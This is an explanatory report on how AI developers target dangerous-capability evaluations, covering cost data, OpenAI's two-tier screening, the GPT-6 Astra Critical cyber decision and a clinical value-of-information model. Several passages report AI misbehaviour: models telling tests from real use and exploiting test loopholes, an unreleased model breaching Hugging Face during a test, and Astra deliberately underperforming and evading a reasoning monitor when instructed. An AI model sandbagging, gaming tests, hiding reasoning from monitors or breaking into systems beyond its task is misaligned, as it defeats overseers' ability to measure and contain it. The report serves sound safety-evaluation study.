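# Concentrating dangerous-capability testing on AI models and risk domains near safety thresholds

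## Why developers do not test every model equally

Before releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, companies test it for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Some of these tests run automatically, while others require a panel of specialists or months of work with human volunteers. Companies cannot run the labor-intensive tests for every model and every danger, so they choose where to use them based in large part on the automated results.

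Developers usually set out their rules for choosing what to test in a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards the developer will put in place. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the frameworks as nested if-then commitments, in which the developer must put particular safeguards in place if a model crosses a set threshold in a given risk domain. A risk domain is a kind of danger that the developer assesses separately. Nearly all the published frameworks cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

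The line is a capability threshold, which developers mostly define in words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons at a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. When Anthropic treats a model as over this line, it adds filters that screen conversations in real time, limits on who may bypass them, and protection against theft of the model.

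"Significantly help" has no unit of measurement, so developers use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a model passes the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the report published with the model), Anthropic concedes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether the model does.

### Three kinds of evidence

The cheapest kind of test is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a program gives the model and scores. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions by PhD-level virologists about the practical know-how needed for laboratory work. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on skills such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. In newer "agentic" benchmarks, the model uses software tools to work through a long task, such as writing the code that operates a laboratory robot. Anyone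 with access can repeat an automated benchmark on the next model. Zhang cautions that automated tests capture little of the back-and-forth between a person and a model that real misuse would involve.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand to find out what dangerous help it can give. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had more than a dozen experts, including virologists and immunologists, work with the model through every stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to dissemination. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights on the level of a world-leading expert). The results depend heavily on who does the probing. When chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1, a later model in the same line, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. Red-team reports also rarely measure what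 the same people could have done with an ordinary search engine, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026).

An uplift trial supplies that comparison by having people attempt a task with or without the model's help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial at Amazon. One group of non-experts wrote attack plans with only a search engine, another used the model from the start, and a third wrote plans without the model and then revised them with it. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure the model gave expert-level instruction across the domains, but the trial confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons.

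Amazon's participants only wrote plans. In a laboratory trial, people have to do the work at the bench, which tests the real danger more closely but takes much longer.

### What the tests cost

Published cost data are incomplete. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the costs of running well-known benchmarks, nearly all of which test general ability. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an account of a laboratory trial by the research group Active Site, along with estimates of the cost of building a biology benchmark. Few dollar figures for expert red-teaming are public, so headcount has to serve as a proxy for cost.

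| Test | People | Time | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of an existing benchmark | Few | Up to a day per task | Under $1 to about $11,000 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| Building a biology benchmark | – | – | $0.4 million (Virology Capabilities Test, estimate) to $2.9 million (LAB-Bench) | METR |
| Expert red-teaming of Claude Mythos Preview | More than a dozen specialists | – | – | Anthropic |
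| Uplift trial on paper: writing a protocol to recover a virus | 28 biologists in three groups | 16 hours of work each | – | Anthropic |
| Uplift trial on paper: attack plans | Non-experts in three groups, with specialists as graders | Up to two sessions | – | Gupta and colleagues |
| Uplift trial in a laboratory | 153 novices, 4 staff | 8 weeks, after long preparation | $1.9 million | METR |

Benchmarks are cheap to run once they are built. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one AI agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. More thorough testing costs more. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, running nine models once on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000. Eight repeats of everything, enough to show how reliable the agents are, would have cost about $320,000.

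A large company can easily afford any of these sums, and METR's account plays down money as a reason for the shortage of trials. Active Site's trial cost about as much as a good benchmark, and most of the expense is fixed, so adding a second model to the same trial is straightforward. Experienced staff and time are in short supply. Active Site's trial needed the full attention of four people for over a year, and four new frontier models came out during that time. A developer typically has days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release.

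A developer that released six models a year and ran a separate laboratory trial for each model in each of four domains would need 24 trials. At Active Site's rates, these would cost roughly $46 million and take close to a hundred years of staff time. Testing several models in one trial would reduce these totals considerably. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, notes that a trial needs a large sample to have a good chance of detecting a real effect, so making each trial smaller would save less than it seems. METR proposes running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year and relying on benchmarks for models released in between.

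### Elicitation and lower bounds

All three kinds of evidence share a weakness. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but failing may only mean that the testers did not bring it out. Bringing out a model's abilities is called elicitation, and testers do it with better prompts, software tools, extra training or more computing time.

Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, so a test of the finished product may measure its willingness to answer more than its knowledge. In 2026, SecureBio, an independent evaluator, asked an OpenAI model to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening software of companies that sell synthetic DNA. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the release version refused outright, while a variant without the trained refusals set a new record on the task. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview,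 it also used versions without safeguards where refusals got in the way. It gave the model tools, rewrote prompts after studying the model's failures, and reported the highest score that any version reached.

Test results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with an 80% chance of success, based on how long a skilled person would need for each task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models could complete tasks of roughly 2 hours when testers allowed 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and 14 hours when they allowed 50 million. If a model's score is still rising when it reaches the token limit, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. On a set of healthcare questions,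 however, every model's score levelled off within its usual limit.

Human trials have a similar problem, since they measure the participants' skill with the model as well as the model itself. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the participants never uploaded an image, although pictures of a failing experiment might have helped the model troubleshoot it. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. They also report that models exploit loopholes in tests, which raises their scores. A high score can also mislead because answering questions about virology is very different from growing a virus. The "lower bound" therefore applies only to ability at the tested task, and the real-world danger may be higher or lower than the score suggests.

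### Screening first

Because tests differ this much in cost, an obvious way to save money is to test in two stages. Developers first screen every model with a cheap test or a simple rule. They follow with an in-depth assessment, using red-teaming, human trials or outside evaluators, only if the screening result is concerning or somebody judges that the model is close to a threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends using benchmarks as a quick preliminary check, then red-teaming if the score points to high potential for misuse. OpenAI calls the second stage a deep dive, Google DeepMind calls it a critical capability assessment, and Anthropic's policy of 2024–2025 called it a comprehensive assessment.

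Developers can screen models without running a test. According to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, the company may omit uplift trials and other high-effort work for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. This reasoning is sound if the new model is weaker, in the respects that matter, than one the company has already examined. The evidence for that usually comes from tests that take little effort.

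Automated tests matter even when developers also run slower evaluations. Red-teaming and trials take so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview and relied on automated scores to argue that the released version had comparable abilities. A flaw in those scores would also have made the expert findings weaker evidence about the released version.

Choosing which models and domains to test in depth can go wrong in two ways. A developer may spend weeks of specialist time on a model that turns out to be harmless. Besides the expense, this keeps the same few specialists from examining something else, and a false alarm may also lead to filters that block legitimate scientific questions. Or the developer may miss a dangerous model, or a whole domain that nobody examined. A neglected domain is harder to correct because there are no test results that could reveal the problem.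 Lowering the bar for in-depth testing reduces misses but increases false alarms, and only a better screen reduces both.

The harm from failing to detect a dangerous capability depends partly on how the model is released. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards if later tests find a problem, and METR's proposal for twice-yearly testing assumes this. But once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall them.

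Whether a developer can defend testing some models less than others depends partly on whether its screening tests predict what an in-depth assessment would find. In biology this has become doubtful, because models now outscore experts on most of the benchmarks, and a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between them.

A threshold defined in words does not indicate how far a model is from reaching it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says that evaluations cannot run constantly, so developers leave a margin before the threshold, measured in months or in training computation. The margin protects only if developers' estimate of how close the model already is to the threshold is roughly correct.

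Judgments about a model's capabilities can go out of date quickly. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, so a finding from half a year ago may describe models that could complete tasks less than half as long as current models can. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

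In most cases the developer sets the threshold, chooses the screening test, interprets the result and decides whether further work is worth delaying a product's release. According to Bengio and colleagues, most risk management of this sort is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

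## OpenAI's two tiers of testing and the GPT-6 Astra decision

In April 2025, OpenAI added two-stage testing to its safety framework. It had begun to improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and wanted tests that could keep pace. In its blog post *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised a growing set of automated tests, along with expert-led "deep dives" to make sure those tests measured the right things.

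In August 2026 OpenAI had to use this procedure on GPT-6 Astra, a model that seemed close to the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level in any risk domain.

### How the procedure works

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks three risk domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the use of AI to speed up AI research). It tracks a danger this closely only if the danger meets five criteria, including that tests can measure it. Partly for this reason, the 2025 revision moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research.

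Each domain has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, and it has committed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

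Before any testing, OpenAI decides whether the framework applies. It covers any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless the company has already documented adequate safeguards for the relevant risks. Covered deployments include every frontier model meant for outside users, any AI agent that substantially advances the state of the art (even if only employees will use it), and any existing model that OpenAI plans to offer in a significantly different way, such as by publishing its weights. Minor updates and distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs) are covered only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", which someone has to notice before formal testing starts.

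Every covered model then goes through OpenAI's automated screen, called the Scalable Evaluations. These tests measure proxies for the dangerous ability, and each has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI aims for few false alarms and few misses. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the most capable settings, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

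Staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to read them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group has three main options. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards. It can find that the model has not crossed one and recommend no further action, if the scores are below the indicative thresholds. Or it can ask for a Deep Dive if it needs more evidence.

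The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### What an indicative threshold measures

OpenAI's biology tests show how the company sets these scores. It used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge to judge whether Astra's biology capability was High. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the thresholds and results.

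| Test | Human comparison | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, 108 open-ended questions | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | Most common expert answer | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 12 PhD experts | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

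For three of the tests, OpenAI set the passing threshold at about the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. With only 12 experts, as on TroubleshootingBench, the scores of two or three people largely determine the threshold.

The framework instead defines a model as High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. None of the four tests involves a novice, but OpenAI reasons that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for such a person, so a model with expert-level knowledge of laboratory problems might remove it. The validity of the indicative threshold depends on that hypothesis.

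Refusals add another uncertainty. Astra declined many of the tacit-knowledge questions, and its score was well below the threshold if refusals counted as failures and well above it if they counted as successes. OpenAI used the higher figure as a cautious upper limit, which put Astra over the threshold on three of the four tests.

### When OpenAI looks deeper

A Deep Dive can include expert red-teaming, consultation with specialists, laboratory studies, work by outside evaluators or anything else the Safety Advisory Group asks for. OpenAI's procedure never requires one. The group can accept low scores as sufficient, and can declare that a model has crossed a threshold based on high scores alone. Even when a model's scores suggest it is close to Critical, the group "retains discretion" over when to request a Deep Dive.

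Outside testing depends on the same decision. OpenAI commits to working with independent evaluators on a model's capabilities only if it judges that the model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Under the framework, an outsider who suspected that the automated tests had missed something could not trigger further testing.

Deep Dives are also meant to check the automated tests, but they do this poorly if they are used only when a score causes concern. Suppose OpenAI screens 20 models, 5 of them exceed an indicative threshold, and the group orders Deep Dives on those 5. The company will learn how many of the 5 alarms were false, but nothing about the other 15 models. If two of those 15 were dangerous, the automated tests would still appear to have missed nothing.

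OpenAI would have to examine some low-scoring models to find such misses. The framework's introduction mentions "periodic deeper dives" to validate the automated tests, and these could find the misses if OpenAI chose models on a schedule instead of by score. OpenAI set no interval or minimum number for these deeper dives.

### From warning to release in four weeks

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments.

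A model meets the Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI tightened security before it had a final answer. It introduced isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It monitored all of Astra's work as an agent and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

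The framework allowed this kind of early action, since OpenAI had promised to start work on safeguards once a model appeared likely to cross a threshold. The company also had a recent reason for caution, because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber test earlier that summer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Underestimating a model can make the testing itself dangerous, because testers decide how tightly to contain a model partly by how capable they think it is.

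Press reports from 18 August differ on how far the assessment of Astra had progressed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already determined that Astra was a Critical risk, which under the framework committed it to pausing development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) says more cautiously that Astra "may have reached" the threshold. This fits better with OpenAI's own chronology, in which the designation came two weeks later. OpenAI also links the two-week pause in some of its training, including some of Astra's, to securing its training systems after the Hugging Face incident, so it is hard to tell how much of the pause was due to the framework.

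On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and declared that its safeguards were sufficient for release. These included training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests, automatic monitoring that could stop it mid-task, and limits on who could use its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI released Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

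The formal designation caused almost no delay because OpenAI had done the work on safeguards during the four weeks when it was still unsure. Acting early also meant that staff did not spend those weeks running attack tests on a possibly Critical model under the company's normal, weaker containment. The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have applied the label as readily if the safeguards had not been finished.

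OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it would probably update the document before any model reached Critical. Astra reached Critical before that update, so OpenAI had to work out what a Critical model required while assessing one.

### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with assessments led by its own experts. It also commissioned tests from Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The percentages for OpenAI's tests come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the other results from OpenAI's system card.

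| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from 41 known flaws in a browser component | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | The same task with 20 newer flaws | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Build attacks from 869 known flaws in various programs | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code (first attempt) | 88.0% | 55.9% |
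| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long, multi-step attacks | 59% | 27% |

OpenAI had doubts about Astra's strongest-looking result, a perfect score on ExploitBench. The software flaws the benchmark uses are public, so Astra could have learned about them in training, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw the testers had given it, but took control of the program by recalling and using a different published flaw.

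OpenAI therefore built a replacement set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, too late for Astra to have seen them in training. Astra scored 39.0% on it. The fall from 100% does not measure the effect of contamination, because the original benchmark gives partial credit and combines five attempts at each flaw, while OpenAI describes the newer result as the rate at which the model achieved full control. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by a similar amount. A more useful comparison is between the two models on the new set, where Astra's score was more than three times Sol's. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

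That discovery was a by-product of the test. Most of OpenAI's automated cyber tests start from known flaws, but the first way of reaching the Critical threshold requires a model to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems. A high score on the tests with known flaws makes it more plausible that a model can do this, but doesn't demonstrate it.

The expert-led assessments came much closer to the definition. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both with strong protections, and asked it to break into each. The model could search the web and run up to 64 helper agents. The specialists supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

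In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack in 29 hours. The specialists then discovered that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find new flaws and use one to gain higher privileges on the machine. OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers of the affected software.

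In ordinary red-teaming, specialists contribute their own skill, but in these tests the model did the work while people chose realistic targets and judged whether a success was genuine. An automated grader might well have counted the first browser attack as a full success. Having the model do the work also made the second stage fast. OpenAI could get an answer about the browser in less than two days of running time, plus staff time to prepare and check the work, whereas a laboratory trial in biology takes months.

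Irregular's results are less dramatic. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, including with attacks through unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model left most of the medium and hard challenges on real systems unsolved and, like Sol, solved none in the hardest category.

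Both sets of results can be right. OpenAI's specialists let Astra search the web and work for more than a day with dozens of helpers, while Irregular kept it off the public internet, so Irregular's results may understate what the model can do. But the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI has described successes on only one browser and one operating system, so it had to judge that Astra could do the same on others.

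That judgment was reasonable and cautious, since the Critical label brought extra obligations. When the framework came out, a critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one "extremely high". With a threshold that high, OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by waiting until Astra fully met it.

### What a perfect score can still show

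A benchmark is saturated when the best models score at or near the maximum. OpenAI dropped two automated tests for judging whether models were High in cybersecurity because newer models had saturated them. ExploitBench is now saturated too, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 100%. OpenAI lists this score among the model's achievements in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, but warns in the system card that contamination may have inflated it.

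A saturated test can still support the conclusion that OpenAI reached on 7 August. If Astra had done badly on known flaws despite serious efforts to elicit its capabilities, OpenAI would have had some reason to think the model was not Critical. Because Astra scored perfectly, OpenAI lacked that evidence and could not rule out the higher level.

The same score is weak evidence of whether the model has actually crossed the threshold. Suppose staff put the chance that it had crossed at 30% before the test. If any strong model would score 100%, whether or not it had crossed, the chance after a perfect score is still 30%. The score also cannot show how much harder a problem the model could solve than the hardest one on the test, or whether the next model is more dangerous than this one.

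How easily a model reaches the maximum score is still informative. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, and it used far fewer tokens than Sol on several other tests. Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much as with the older model. A developer that recorded cost as well as score could keep comparing models for a while after scores stopped rising. Cost also matters for safety, because more people can afford cheaper attacks.

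OpenAI's written account also omits indicative thresholds for cybersecurity, though it gives them for biology. Readers therefore cannot check whether Astra exceeded a score fixed in advance or whether staff judged its scores high enough after seeing them. The distinction may not matter much for a model this far ahead of its predecessor, but it would matter for one that improved only slightly, because the company would have more room to interpret the results in its own favor.

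The automated tests helped identify the problem within days and showed that Astra was a large improvement over Sol across several kinds of task. The expert-led work supplied the direct evidence for the designation, and Irregular's tests gave some idea of the model's limits. But experts were involved from the start, since OpenAI cited their assessments as well as test results on 7 August, so the case is weak evidence that automated tests alone could have identified the problem.

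### Precaution and low scores in biology

OpenAI had already taken precautions against biological risks that it had not confirmed. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it announced stronger safeguards and more work with outside experts. It later cited this precedent when it took similar steps for Astra. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could operate a computer on a user's behalf, as High in biology, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

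More than a year later, the biology question is still open. OpenAI treats Astra as High "precautionarily" but says further laboratory studies with human participants may change that conclusion. It suspects that two of the three tests on which the model passed the threshold are saturated. The cyber question took less than four weeks to answer because specialists could let the model attack real software in a closed environment and see whether the attacks worked. Nobody can safely ask novices to make a biological weapon, so researchers have to run slow trials with harmless substitutes.

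A precautionary label protects against a missed danger while the evidence is incomplete. But if nobody funds the research that would settle the matter, the label can last indefinitely, and so can any needless blocking of legitimate questions.

OpenAI relied more on low scores when it decided that Astra was not Critical in biology. It used four tests in which the model predicts the results of mostly unpublished laboratory experiments, and Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI set their thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It describes choosing the thresholds as difficult and the results as preliminary.

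The tests the company was retiring show how an automated screen can go wrong. In one, the model had to pick out proteins that would bind to a target, without knowing how many of the candidates were correct. Some versions of the model worked out from a label in the test software that exactly one was correct. Astra still scored 0% on this test, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor.

For AI self-improvement, OpenAI published only automated results. Astra scored 78% on 41 real bugs from the company's research that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI says this was below its indicative threshold for High but does not give the threshold.

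A low score is reassuring only if the model did not underperform deliberately. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do worse on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught the deliberate mistakes less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behavior reliably if the model hid it. OpenAI reports no sign that Astra did this unprompted in the capability tests, but the finding still weakens the case for taking no further action after low scores, which is the part of the procedure that saves the most work.

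### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin, the company thought the document, much of which dates from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December, but it has released several related documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California and EU law, came out in May, before the rewrite was announced. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, gives early guidelines for structured safety arguments during training, which OpenAI said it was still working to codify in a framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers precautions at each stage from research to public release.

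It is therefore unknown whether the new framework will keep the two tiers. OpenAI used both for Astra after announcing the rewrite, which suggests it still finds the division useful.

One of OpenAI's new rules depends on a model's general capability, whatever its scores on tests for particular dangers. Constantin reports that the company now requires its new monitoring, which uses about 20% extra computing, for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule would have covered a model whose cyber abilities OpenAI had underestimated, provided that its general capability was clear. If the new framework relies more on rules of this kind, a mistake in the automated tests will do less damage during development. OpenAI would still need to know what a model can do to decide who may use it and which requests to block.

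## When a test is worth its cost: a model from clinical medicine

A diagnostic test costs money, can hurt the patient and sometimes gives a wrong result, so a doctor who is already fairly sure of a diagnosis may do better to skip it. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a rule for when to do so in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Their rule also fits an AI developer deciding whether to pay for an in-depth assessment of a model, though the developer has much less data to put into it.

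A doctor can treat the patient, do nothing, or run a test and use the result to decide whether to treat. The choice depends on how likely the doctor thinks the patient is to have the disease. Below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two thresholds, testing is worthwhile.

### A medical example

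*Clinical decision theory* (Habbema, 1995) considers a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. Without treatment, a patient with a clot has a 10% chance of dying from it in the short term. Blood-thinning drugs cut that risk to 2%, but they carry a 1% risk of fatal bleeding for a patient who has no clot. Treatment therefore lowers the risk of death by 8 percentage points if there is a clot and raises it by 1 point if there is not. The two effects balance when the chance of a clot is one in nine (11.1%), because among nine such patients, one would gain 8 points from treatment and the other eight would lose 1 point each.

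The doctor can also order venography, an X-ray of the veins. Habbema assumes that its result is always right but that the test kills 0.2% of patients. If the chance of a clot is only 2%, doing nothing adds 0.16 points to the patient's risk on average, less than the test would. If the chance is 90%, treating at once adds 0.1 points, because the patient probably needs the drugs anyway. Venography is worth its risk only when the chance of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%.

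### From patients to models

For an AI developer, the "disease" is that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the "treatment" is a set of strong safeguards. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed. Two losses then matter:

- L is the net loss from releasing a crossed model without strong safeguards. It equals the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, minus what they would have cost.
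- C is the cost of putting strong safeguards on a model that did not need them, including engineering work, delay and the legitimate questions that filters block.

A developer that releases the model without strong safeguards has an expected loss of pL. If it adds the safeguards, its expected loss is (1 − p)C. The break-even probability is the point where these are equal:

pL = (1 − p)C, so p = C / (C + L)

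If L is nine times C, the break-even probability is 10%. A developer that cannot test should add the safeguards only if the probability is higher than that.

Without a test, the developer would accept the smaller of the two expected losses. A test that was always right would remove that loss, so it would be worth min(pL, (1 − p)C). The table uses C = 1 and L = 9.

| Probability of having crossed | Expected loss without safeguards | Expected loss with safeguards | Value of perfect information |
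|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 4.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A test is most valuable at the break-even probability, where the developer is least sure whether to use the safeguards. This may be far from 50%, where it is least sure whether the model is dangerous. At 1%, the test would almost always confirm that the developer could do without the safeguards. At 50%, the developer has little doubt that it should use them, because a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

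Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a test's result before deciding. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer gave a general account of it in 1961. Zhang and Esposito (2026) apply that account to the evaluation of AI products in *Reliability of AI Agents*. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the theory back to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments and lists Ronald Howard among those who developed it further.

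Part of the idea goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce's 1884 paper on tornado forecasts, which *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) cites. Peirce calculated the profit from correct warnings minus the loss from false ones. But he did not consider places where tornadoes are so likely that people would take precautions without a forecast, so his formula has no upper threshold.

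### Tests that make mistakes

A real test misses some models that have crossed the threshold and flags some that haven't. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of models over the threshold that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of the rest that it clears. T is the cost of running the test, including any delay while the developer waits for the result.

Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, finds the band by writing down the expected cost of each option and working out where two of them are equal. For a developer that tests first and follows the result, the expected loss has three parts, from misses, false alarms and the test itself:

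p(1 − Se)L + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)C + T

Setting this equal to pL, the loss from releasing without safeguards, gives the lower threshold. Setting it equal to (1 − p)C, the loss from adding them without a test, gives the upper one. These are Pauker and Kassirer's formulas as Böttcher and Felder present them, with the letters changed to match the AI case:

Testing threshold = [(1 − Sp)C + T] / [(1 − Sp)C + Se × L]

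Test-treatment threshold = [Sp × C − T] / [Sp × C + (1 − Se)L]

If a test has a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8 and a cost of 0.1, and again C = 1 and L = 9, the expected loss from testing first is 0.3 + 0.7p. This equals 9p when p is 0.3/8.3, or about 3.6%, and it equals 1 − p when p is 0.7/1.7, or about 41%. The developer should run the test only on models whose p is between those two values. The test is most valuable when p is 10%, where it is worth 0.63 before its cost and 0.53 after.

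Making the test free would widen the band only a little, to between 2.4% and 47%. If a model has a 1% chance of having crossed the threshold, a positive result raises that chance to about 4%, because most positive results at such low odds are false. That is still below the 10% break-even point, so the developer would release the model without strong safeguards whatever the result.

The band narrows as the test becomes more expensive. At a cost of 0.5, it runs from 8.4% to 18%, and at 0.63 it disappears. If needless safeguards would cost $19 million, a test cost of 0.1 corresponds to $1.9 million, about the price of Active Site's laboratory trial in biology. But if a trial delayed a release for months, the delay could cost the developer far more than the fees, and the trial might not be worthwhile for any value of p.

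Screening first can identify which models are worth the cost of an in-depth assessment. Suppose that assessment has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 and costs 0.3. It is worth running directly on models with a probability between 4.1% and 46%, so a model at 3% falls just below the range. With a nearly free screen that has the same error rates as the earlier test, a positive result would raise that 3% to 12%, and a negative result would lower it to 0.4%. The developer could then run the in-depth assessment only on models that the screen had flagged, although using two tests in sequence introduces errors of its own.

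This approach depends on knowing how accurate the tests are. Doctors can compare a new test with an established one. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports that rapid genetic tests for tuberculosis have a sensitivity of 73–91% and a specificity of 96–98%, measured against growing the bacteria in a laboratory. AI developers rarely have an established test for dangerous capabilities to compare against.

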